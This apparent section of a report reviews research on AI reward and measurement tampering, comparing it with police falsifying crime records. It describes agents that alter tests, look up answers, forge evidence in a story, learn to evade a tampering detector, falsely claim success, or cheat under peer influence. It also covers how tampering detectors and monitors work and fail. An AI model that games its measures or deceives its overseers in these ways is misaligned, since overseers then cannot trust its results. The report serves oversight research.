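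5. The agent makes the second action more or less likely in future, depending on the score it received.

Suppose an agent can either work or tamper. The supervisor gives 1 for working and 0 for tampering, but whenever the agent tampers, the blocks add 10 to whatever score comes through. The agent currently chooses each action half the time.

| Action the supervisor scores | Score received if the agent works | Score received if the agent tampers | Average |
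|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 1 | 11 | 6 |
| Tampering | 0 | 10 | 5 |

An ordinary agent asks only about the action it has just taken, and receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Under decoupled approval, the false 10 is as likely to arrive when the agent asks about working as when it asks about tampering. Both averages therefore rise by 5, working stays ahead by 1, and the agent learns to work.

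The general argument is short. Let *A*(*k*) be the supervisor's approval of the action *k* that the agent asks about, *e* the error that tampering adds, and *g*(*k*) the change to the agent's settings that makes *k* more likely. At each step the agent changes its settings in proportion to

(*A*(*k*) + *e*) × *g*(*k*).

The error depends on the action the agent took, and *k* is independent of that action. The average change is therefore

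average of *A*(*k*) × *g*(*k*) + (average of *e*) × (average of *g*(*k*)).

The average of *g*(*k*) is zero because the action probabilities always add up to one, so raising one lowers others. The second term therefore also averages to zero, however large the error is. On average, the agent learns what it would have learned from a channel without the error, although a large error still makes individual steps erratic.

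The supervisor doesn't need to recognise tampering for this argument to hold. Like the supervisor in the example, one who had never thought about the blocks would give dragging them a low score, because it collects no apples.

### What the agents did

Uesato and colleagues tested the method on a task where small apples are worth 1 point each and a large apple, behind a locked door, is worth 10. Standing on a sensor opens the door, and taking the large apple ends the attempt, so the best plan is to collect the small apples first. They counted an attempt as tampering if the received reward ever differed from the true reward by more than 10.

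The study used agents trained with two common techniques: policy gradients, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, and Q-learning, which estimates how good each action is. For comparison, it included an agent whose reward came through a secure channel.

| Agent | Attempts with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Secure channel | 6% | 14.8 |
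| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |

The ordinary agent went straight to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples. The agent with the secure channel gained nothing by moving the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of attempts, which is a reasonable estimate of how often an agent does so by accident. An agent trained using decoupled approval with policy gradients matched that rate.

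Much of the reduction in tampering came before any decoupling. Agents that learned from approval of their own latest action tampered in 18% or 26% of attempts, against 78% for ordinary reinforcement learning. They maximised approval one step at a time, so they gained nothing by crossing the room to tamper later. Instead they collected apples, and they interfered with the blocks only when they came close to them. Decoupling then removed most of the remaining difference from the secure agent. The approval agents' tampering rates varied by less than 3% between training runs, but the researchers trained each agent only twice.

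Uesato and colleagues also tried penalising tampering that a trained detector noticed, and the agent eventually learned to tamper without setting off the detector.

The Q-learning version needed an extra correction for how often the agent asked about each action. Without it, tampering rose from 12% to 19%. Both versions used the same supervisor and the same scores, so an agent's incentives depend on the details of how it learns as well as on what its designers reward.

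### Where decoupled approval can fail

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score of every action the agent might ask about. Uesato and colleagues think this assumption is too strong for many real settings. An action may raise its own score more than the scores of other actions, as when a program that redesigns crime report forms also writes a memo praising shorter forms.

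In the earlier example, suppose that tampering adds 10 only to questions about tampering. If the agent tampers half the time, those questions score 5 on average and questions about working score 1, so the agent learns to tamper more. But if it tampers less than 10% of the time, tampering averages below 1 and working scores higher. This fits the researchers' unproven suspicion that the method could still work if the agent rarely chooses such actions at first.

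The supervisor must also know what good work looks like. In the experiments, approval came from a neural network that the researchers had already trained on a secure version of the same task. It could instantly evaluate any action, including actions the agent never took. Most agents trained for roughly 100 million steps. Human supervisors cannot give feedback that many times, and they would find it hard to judge what would have happened if an agent had done something else.

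The difficulty is greater for crime because the supervisor would have to know which police actions prevent harm. Decoupled approval protects the supervisor's judgement from interference on its way to the agent, but the supervisor still has to judge the actions correctly.

### Flawed tests and altered records

Most recent evidence about AI systems and their scores involves large language models working as agents that can write and run programs. Exploiting a badly chosen reward is easy to confuse with tampering with the reward itself. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, give an early example of the first. Researchers wanted a robot to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The robot flipped the red block over instead. The height was measured correctly, but the researchers had rewarded the wrong thing. Krakovna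 and colleagues contrast this with reward tampering, in which an agent changes the representation of its objective, for instance by setting its own reward to a high value.

The robot is like a police department that moves detectives from fraud to car theft because only car theft counts towards its performance figures. When an agent edits its own score, it is acting more like a police captain who changes the codes under which crimes are recorded.

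NIST, the US standards agency, summarised several findings about language models in late 2025. Sorting them by what the models did shows that only part of this evidence concerns altered records:

| Who found it | What the models did | Did they alter the measure? |
|---|---|---|
| METR, which evaluates AI models | Changed the tests or the scoring code | Yes |
| METR | Obtained an existing answer used to check their work | No |
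| Scale AI, a company that also evaluates models | Looked up benchmark answers on the internet | No |
| Users of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs | Found later versions of the code in the project's history | No |
| Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic | Cheated on deliberately impossible tasks | Depends on the method |

METR observed the clearest case of tampering. An agent that has to make a program run correctly can change the test so that the faulty program passes, which improves the score but leaves the fault in place. METR saw models attempt such changes, often successfully, when it evaluated them on software development and AI research. Everitt and colleagues would call this tampering with the rule that computes the reward, whereas moving blocks in REALab changes the information the agent receives.

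When Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, a website that hosts many of the benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. This is roughly how much they had gained from the site, though some of that gain may have been legitimate, since the site also hosts a lot of ordinary technical material.

Researchers measured cheating directly by building versions of common benchmarks that have no honest solution. Every pass on these versions is a cheat, so nobody has to inspect the work to tell honest passes from dishonest ones, as they would on a normal benchmark. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more often.

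The same models may cheat on only a minority of ordinary tasks. Suppose a model solves 80% of ordinary tasks honestly and cheats on 60% of those it cannot solve. It will cheat on 12% of all tasks and appear to solve 92%. The impossible version measures the 60%, which is how often the model cheats when honest work fails. A commander with a rising robbery count also has most reason to change the records when honest work fails.

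NIST counts a result as cheating if it defeats the evaluator's intention, even if the model broke no explicit instruction. This definition is sensible for judging whether a test works, but it means these figures cannot show whether a model, in any sense, knew it was doing something wrong.

### How evaluators count a cheat

Evaluators who find cheating must decide how to score it. METR publishes "time horizons" for AI models. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR reported that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated.

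A model's measured time horizon depends on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks that each take a person eight hours. It completes 40 honestly, passes 20 by cheating and fails 40. If the evaluator counts the 20 cheated tasks as successes, the model's success rate is 60% and its time horizon is longer than eight hours. If they count as failures, the rate is 40% and the horizon is shorter than eight hours. If the evaluator leaves them out, the rate is 40 out of 80, or 50%, and the horizon is exactly eight hours.

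Counting cheated tasks as failures estimates how often a user would get honest work, but it can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do some of those tasks properly. Leaving them out assumes that the model would have done as well on those tasks as on the others, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't do. Counting them as successes gives the model as much credit for changing a test as for repairing the program, which few users would want. Readers can allow for the choice of rule only if the evaluator discloses it, as with a change in crime recording rules.

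### From tests to ordinary use

The findings that NIST summarised come from evaluations, which often use hard tasks, automatic scoring and no step-by-step supervision, so models may cheat at different rates in ordinary work. A programmer who reads every change would notice an edited test, but a company that merges code whenever the tests pass might not. The impossible tasks are the least like ordinary use, because researchers designed them to have no honest solution.

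*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases of surprising behaviour by AI systems, 16 of them newly documented accounts from the researchers involved. It mostly leaves out tests designed to provoke manipulation and presents cases where the behaviour appeared while researchers were trying to do something else. In one case, a system sought out drug-induced hallucinations inside a video game to feign success.

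The collection is good evidence that such behaviour occurs without anyone trying to provoke it. It can't show how often this happens, because people submit the surprising cases and forget the many uneventful ones. Most of its accounts also come from research, where a model usually has more freedom than one that a police force uses to fill in forms.

### When the record is also the work

Whether an agent tampers depends on whether it can and whether tampering benefits it. Kumar and colleagues list several conditions that affect this. One especially relevant to crime recording is whether the agent has to handle the measuring equipment to do its job, which makes tampering harder to avoid. In the apple task, an agent could do well without going near the blocks. But a program that writes and classifies crime reports is always handling the measure, because the police count those reports.

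If a city scored a program that only records crimes on *M*, the number of recorded crimes, the program could improve its score only by changing what it recorded, because it can't prevent crimes. An agent that also assigned patrols could lower *M* by preventing crimes, but falsifying records would still be quicker.

Today's drafting tools have access to the records but no known reward for lowering the count. The programming agents had a reward for passing tests and enough access to change them. A police department could create both conditions without specialised software, for example by giving a general-purpose agent access to its records system and asking it to help lower the figures for the next CompStat meeting.

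Kumar and colleagues propose to remedy this by keeping the feedback where the agent cannot alter it. For crime, that would mean scoring the agent on data it does not record, such as hospital treatment for stab wounds or a victim survey. Both sources have gaps, so the agent would learn slowly and from noisy results. A department that wanted faster results would be tempted to use its own crime count, which is available every morning.

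## Detecting measurement tampering by an AI system

Scoring an AI agent on data it can't alter would remove much of the incentive to tamper, and decoupled approval can weaken it further. Where neither is practical, someone has to work out which good results are real. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned this into a problem with a numerical score so that researchers could compare methods.

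### When all the measurements look good

After an AI system carries out a plan, an overseer may use several measurements to check whether it achieved the desired outcome. If any measurement indicates failure, the overseer has a reason to investigate. The hard cases are those in which every measurement indicates success. Such a case is a real success if the outcome occurred and a fake success if it did not.

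The overseer has two sets of cases. The trusted set contains cases simple enough for people to be sure that nobody tampered with the measurements, so the measurements are correct. The untrusted set contains cases that people can't follow, so the overseer knows the measurements but not whether the outcome occurred. A company might end up with both sets if it first trained an AI system to imitate people, whose methods the company understood, and then rewarded the system for results until people could no longer understand its methods.

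The overseer also has a language model trained to predict the measurements from a description of the actions. The task is to turn this model into a detector that separates real successes from fake ones, without giving it any labelled examples of fake ones.

Roger and colleagues scored each detector by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen real success above a randomly chosen fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. They knew the true outcomes but used them only to score the detectors and to train a comparison detector, whose score they treated as the upper limit for the others.

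### Four test sets

The simplest test set consists of short computer programs. Each program begins with a "vault", a list containing a diamond. A "protector" and a "robber" then run several commands, and three measurements check the shine of the vault's shiniest item, the hardness of its hardest item and the vault's printed contents. If the robber removes the diamond but leaves a rock that is just as hard, the hardness check still passes. If the protector has also rewritten the other two checks, all three pass even though the diamond is gone.

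| Test set | Desired outcome | Measurements | How a fake success arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | The diamond is still in the vault | Shine, hardness, printed contents | Commands leave a substitute or rewrite the checks |
| Stories | An AI system meets a profit target | Bank website, call to the bank, transaction records | The AI system in the story forges the evidence |
| Text | A certain condition is true of a text | Three features of a rewritten version | Other conditions add similar features |
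| Programs | A program is correct | Five to ten test cases | The program passes them but fails on other inputs |

The stories most resemble an audit. In one, an AI system told to make $5 billion in two months plans to convince its overseers that it has succeeded by creating a counterfeit bank website and false transaction records. GPT-4, a language model, wrote the stories and also generated the answers about what an auditor would find and whether the money was really there. The answers treated as true are therefore one model's estimates of how a fictional plan would turn out.

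Roger and colleagues describe the text set as very artificial and convoluted. The program set is more realistic, but nobody interferes with its tests. One faulty program is supposed to add two numbers but doubles the first instead, so it passes tests that add 1 to 1 and 2 to 2. The policing equivalent is closer to a poor proxy for crime than to a falsified record.

### Looking inside the predictor

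A model may have to work out whether the diamond is in the vault before it can predict the three measurements. If so, the numbers it calculates internally for each case contain information about the diamond. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to extract information from those numbers.

The most successful probe learned from botched tampering. Suppose the diamond has gone, and an agent has a probability *p* of faking each of *k* measurements, independently of the others. It fakes all of them with probability *p*ᵏ, and the probability that some pass and others fail is

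1 − *p*ᵏ − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If the agent has an independent 0.8 chance of successfully tampering with each of three measurements, it deceives the overseer completely about 51% of the time and leaves contradictory measurements 48% of the time. The overseer can recognise the contradictory cases without knowing the truth. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish these cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases where all the measurements passed. This works if successful tampering resembles failed tampering inside the model.

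A second kind, the "dirtiness" probe, learned to distinguish trusted successes from untrusted ones, on the guess that fake successes would look stranger than real ones. Another method, concept erasure, first removed information about the measurements. Let *z* be the model's internal activity in one case. Let *n* be a direction of length 1, pointing from the average activity in untrusted cases where some measurement failed to the average where all passed. The method replaces *z* with

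*z* − (*z* · *n*)*n*,

which deletes the part of *z* that lies along *n*. It then trains a probe on the trusted cases, in the hope that what remains reflects the diamond itself.

The last main method, exclusion fine-tuning, retrained the model to predict whether all the measurements would pass. The training data left out untrusted cases in which every measurement passed, because some of those passes were fake.

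### Scores and the remaining gap

On the diamond set, the probe for botched tampering scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89. A simplified version of exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.90, so the theory behind the full method probably doesn't explain its success. Roger and colleagues write in their results that no method came close to the ceiling, but in their summary they write that four did.

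A score of 0.93 can still mean many false alarms. The researchers showed that an overseer could choose a cut-off without knowing the true outcomes, and the best probe then missed only 3.8% of fake successes. They don't report what share of real successes it flagged, but if the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, it would be about 38%. The diamond training data contained four real successes for every fake one, so at that rate about three in five flags would be wrong.

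Results were worse on the other datasets. On the stories, the probe for botched tampering was again the best method, but it scored well below a nearly perfect ceiling. Some simpler methods scored below 0.5 there, which means they tended to rank fake successes above real ones. On the text set, two probes beat chance but did not come close to the ceiling. On the programs, no new method beat the simplest ones.

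When the researchers replaced Python's keywords and symbols with random letters, the detectors did about as well as before. This makes the diamond result less impressive, because the detectors may have relied more on regularities in how the researchers generated the programs than on an understanding of code.

The researchers wrote the tampering into the data themselves, so no detection method was tested against an agent trying to evade it. An agent rewarded only when all its measurements agree would also learn to make fewer botched attempts at tampering, leaving the best probe with fewer examples to train on. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering to make up for the shortage.

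### A city that wants fewer robberies

Suppose a city puts an AI agent in charge of reducing street robbery. The agent assigns patrols, designs the online report form and routes emergency calls. Each month, the city checks recorded robberies, calls logged as robberies and a text-message survey of residents.

If fewer people are robbed, all three measures should fall, which is a real success. The agent can fake this success by adding required fields to the form, sending callers to an automated line that logs most of them as reporting lost property, and texting the survey only to people in quiet streets. If it doesn't tamper with the survey, the survey results will contradict the other two measures. The trusted set would be the months before the agent took over, if an audit had re-checked their records and found them accurate. A detector would examine the agent's actions each month, using a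 model trained to predict the three measures.

The city would have much less data than the researchers had. Ten districts produce 120 monthly results a year, while each version of the diamond dataset had 25,000 training cases. Contradictory measures are also weaker evidence of tampering in policing, because residents who come to trust the police may make more calls while robberies fall.

Crime can fall while police also downgrade some offences, whereas the diamond is either there or gone. When Roger and colleagues scored detectors on the diamond dataset, they left out cases where the diamond was safe but some measurement would have passed even with the diamond gone. Those cases most closely match what probably happened in Washington.

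The city would have trouble even finding out whether its detector worked, because the true number of robberies is unknown.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

A model could correctly predict that recorded robberies will fall even though its internal activity contains information that just as many people will be robbed as before. Getting the model to report that information is called eliciting latent knowledge. Paul Christiano, Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra set out the problem in a 2021 technical report, which also inspired the diamond test.

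Training a model to answer "Was this person robbed?" correctly in cases where people know the answer could teach it either of two rules. It might learn to report whether the person was robbed, or whether the records would show a robbery. In 500 trusted cases with accurate records, both rules give 500 correct answers. They differ only when someone has falsified the record, and the trainers have no correct answers for those cases.

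Asking a model directly can work when the question is easy enough. Roger and colleagues treated GPT-4's answers about their stories as correct. They expect this approach to fail when a model can tell more from the data than people can, because its training text contains many examples of what people believe but no answers that people couldn't have worked out themselves.

The researchers think it is easier to detect tampering than to elicit most hidden knowledge, because botched attempts leave evidence and because measurements agree for different reasons in real and fake successes. In the example, recorded robberies, calls and survey answers all fall in a real success because fewer people are robbed, whereas in a fake one each falls because of a separate change. If researchers could trace why a model predicts fewer recorded robberies, they could check whether the same reason also leads it to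 predict fewer calls. The researchers call their optimism "quite speculative", and nobody has shown that large models organise their predictions this neatly.

Evidence from botched attempts could also implicate an innocent agent. Suppose a precinct commander tries to falsify the robbery records and the agent prevents it. A detector might flag the case because it contains signs of attempted tampering, even though the final figure is correct.

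### What later detectors achieved

Later studies have mostly tested related problems on other data, so their scores don't show directly whether the gap has narrowed. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) examines detectors that learn what a model's internal activity normally looks like and flag departures from it. "Quirky" models are ones that researchers have deliberately trained to answer differently in certain contexts. The study used one model from Mistral and one from Meta, and scored the detectors on the same scale from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfection:

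| Task | Average score, Mistral model | Average score, Meta model |
|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Population | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Hemisphere | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Inference between sentences | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

The detectors did well on arithmetic with both models. On the population task, they did well with one model but no better than guessing with the other. The best single detector scored 1.00 on arithmetic with both models, but an overseer would need known examples of anomalies to identify it.

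Other researchers use a second language model to read an agent's work and flag cheating. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) reports that one such monitor, with 8 billion parameters, flagged 77 of 162 honest failures and 39 of 113 honest successes. The agent had attempted only four exploits in that batch, so even if the monitor caught them all, 116 of its 120 flags would have been false alarms. A second version of the monitoring setup still flagged more than a quarter of the honest work.

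Most of the agent's honest failures came from not marking finished work as complete, so its visible score was lower than its real progress. The monitor therefore wasn't reacting to inflated scores.

Google's Gemini, a more capable monitor, flagged only one of 44 honest submissions in another part of the study. Only nine of the 44 were successes, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of nearly 30% on successful work. The result supports using a stronger monitor, but a low false-alarm rate is useful only if the monitor also catches cheating. A 3-billion-parameter monitor flagged only five of the 275 honest submissions, and a monitor that never flagged anything would raise no false alarms.

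### Is police history encouraging?

In *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (2020), a response to Christiano's essay, Sam Clarke argued that most human institutions are at least somewhat interpretable, meaning that others can work out why they act as they do. People who tamper with measurements are therefore prone to being caught, as eventually happened with CompStat. Machine-learning systems are hard to interpret, so Clarke thought their tampering might be harder to catch.

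Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that such systems are much more interpretable than humans. If software replaces one officer, detection should be no harder than before. Shah accepted that a single system replacing a whole institution would probably be less interpretable than the institution, but he guessed that in the scenario Clarke discussed, AI systems would mostly replace individual people.

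A commenter called Ofer disputed the comparison, writing that it is easier to understand why a newspaper editor put an article on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed someone a post, especially since one can ask the editor. Shah thought his remark about institutions had already covered this. Ofer meant that replacing even a single editor could make decisions harder to understand.

Clarke conceded that he had been thinking of whole institutions and that Shah's version fitted the scenario better. But Clarke doubted that AI systems would replace people one for one. For example, an AI chief executive could copy itself into the intern's job. Competition might also favour organisations that outsiders find hard to understand. Shah largely agreed, and said his own argument for expecting a similar amount of interpretability was not particularly strong.

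Clarke's claim about people depends heavily on the word "eventually". The Los Angeles Times found misclassified assaults going back eight years. We also hear only about tampering that somebody discovered, so we can't work out from known cases what share of tamperers get caught.

Shah was right that researchers have better access to a model than to a police captain. They can record everything it calculates and run the same case again with one word changed. But they can record a model's activity without understanding it. The 2025 anomaly detectors had full access to both models' internal activity and still failed on several tasks.

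People can now question many AI systems in plain language, which bears on Ofer's point about asking the editor, but the answers are often wrong. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines 1,730 failed attempts at customer-service tasks. The share in which the agent claimed success ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for a Qwen model trained to reason before answering. When the Qwen model falsely claimed success, its written reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had, so a person who read the reasoning to verify the claim might become more convinced of it.

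People's answers about whether they tampered with records aren't always reliable either. Captain Donigian admitted downgrading thefts in Washington, while Commander Pulliam maintained that his changes were corrections. No study in this report gives people and AI systems the same chance to tamper and has the same inspectors check both, so none directly tests which are easier to catch.

### Agents told about an auditor

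Researchers can test AI agents in ways that no police force would allow. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, examined whether theories about the influence of delinquent friends apply to agents, and whether an auditor changes the agents' behaviour.

In November 2026, researchers ran 420 teams, each with three copies of one AI model and a fourth member whose message the researchers had written. Seven models took part. Each agent had its own programming task, and it could pass all five tests only by cheating, because one test contradicted the instructions. For example, an agent had to apply the correct rule for leap years, but a test expected 1900 to be a leap year.

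The agents were told that three earlier attempts had failed and that they should not discuss their tasks with each other. Half the teams, chosen at random, were also told that a human auditor reviewed the team chat. Separately, the scripted teammate admitted to cheating in a third of the teams, said it had reported the faulty test honestly in another third, and stayed silent in the rest.

Ozer and colleagues predicted that agents would discuss their tasks less if they knew about the auditor. Instead, 40 of the 630 agents who were told about the auditor posted about their tasks, compared with 20 of the 630 who were not. After adjusting for differences between models, tasks and teammates, the odds of posting were 2.45 times as high for agents who were told (95% confidence interval 1.42 to 5.42).

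Most posts pointed out the faulty test, and 12 were addressed to "the team lead". The researchers suggest that the agents treated the auditor as someone to report to. This explanation fits the messages, but the researchers proposed it after their prediction had failed, and only 60 agents posted. DeepSeek V4 Pro accounted for 43 of them. Among the other six models, 16 agents posted when told about the auditor and one posted when not told.

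The sentence about the auditor concerned only the chat, but the agents told about it also cheated somewhat less:

| Scripted teammate | Cheated, told about auditor | Cheated, not told |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted cheating | 62.4% | 70.0% |
| Stayed silent | 61.4% | 64.3% |
| Reported the problem honestly | 52.4% | 59.0% |

This comparison was exploratory. The researchers had not predicted the difference and give no significance test for it, so another experiment would have to confirm it.

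Cheating, if anything, fell when the audit was announced, but an auditor who counted forbidden posts would conclude that the announcement had doubled misconduct. Counts of reported rapes can mislead in the same way after a campaign that encourages victims to come forward.

The teammate's message also affected how often agents cheated. Overall, 62.9% cheated alongside a silent teammate, 66.2% after the teammate admitted cheating and 55.7% after it reported honestly. DeepSeek agents changed most, with 78% cheating alongside a silent teammate, 98% after an admission and 45% after an honest report. GPT-5.6 Sol agents always cheated and never read the message, and most of them had written the false answer into their code before the teammate sent it.

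Some agents also adopted the teammate's excuse that everyone cheated on such faulty tests. Among agents that cheated, 13.7% described cheating as normal after hearing this excuse, compared with 3.4% of those with a silent teammate. Several called it the team's norm. An auditor who read only the chat would have missed almost all of this influence, which showed up in the agents' code, private reasoning and final reports. Of the 420 agents whose teammate admitted cheating, 332 read the message, but agents in only nine of the 140 teams posted anything in the chat.

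Telling agents about the auditor had little effect on whether they reported the cheating teammate to the user. They reported it in 31.0% of final reports when told and 29.0% otherwise, a difference that was not statistically significant. Reporting rates varied far more by model. The two Claude models never cheated, and they reported the teammate in 87% to 97% of cases, while no other model did so in more than 20%.

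These differences matter for Clarke's remark about copies, because a hundred copies of a model that always cheats may include none that objects to false records. A police station with 100 officers may include someone who does object, as Adrian Schoolcraft did in Brooklyn. Ozer and colleagues suggest placing agents that readily report misconduct in teams with agents that readily cheat, but they didn't test whether this works. In 60 extra teams that mixed models from different companies, an honest message from the scripted teammate did not lower cheating, though these teams were too few for a firm conclusion.

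The results cover seven models under one kind of pressure, with a single message from a teammate. Mentioning an auditor in one sentence is also a weak form of auditing, because the agents faced no consequences for what the auditor might find.

### Measures within an agent's reach

Ozer and colleagues could count the cheating because they restored the original test files and ran each agent's final program themselves, instead of relying on what the agents wrote about it. An agent could edit its own copy of a test, but those edits didn't affect the researchers' check.

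An auditor who lacks such a copy can still learn from records the agent controls, but adding more of them may not help much. If an agent has an 80% chance of faking each of three independent records, it will fake all three about half the time. If all three come from one database that it can edit, faking one may fake them all, which would raise the chance of faking all three to 80% and leave no contradiction to alert the auditor.

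An evaluation that is independent of an AI agent may not be independent of the agent's developer. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that AI evaluations are subject to the same competitive pressures as the products they assess. The essay compares this to Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and changed the car's performance during it. Volkswagen didn't control the tests, but it had designed its cars around them.

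A model's parameters normally stay fixed during a test, so the essay's claim that models learn from an evaluation while taking it is too strong. The adaptation happens when a developer trains the model, or its successor, on similar material. The essay also gives an example of this, OpenAI's disclosure that parts of several standard benchmarks had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data. An evaluator can reduce this risk by keeping test questions private and replacing those that leak.

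The essay recommends using several evaluators with different incentives, regularly checking whether each measure still tracks what it is supposed to, and giving benchmarks an expiry date. These proposals are sensible, but the essay includes no experiment showing how well they work. Several evaluators will still miss the same things if they all rely on the developer's logs, as would several auditors who all sampled finished crime reports.

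Testing before release can also miss tampering that begins only once a system is in use. An agent that records crime might classify test cases correctly and still change its classifications once a department starts rewarding it for lower figures. According to the essay, NIST found in March 2026 that pre-release tests had become increasingly sophisticated while monitoring of systems in use remained underdeveloped.

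For the robbery agent, the city could therefore hire an evaluator that neither the developer nor the police department pays or can dismiss. The evaluator would need its own access to the original call recordings and a random sample of callers to ring back. It could use the agent's logs to decide where else to look, but it would have to judge the agent by what those callers said had happened.
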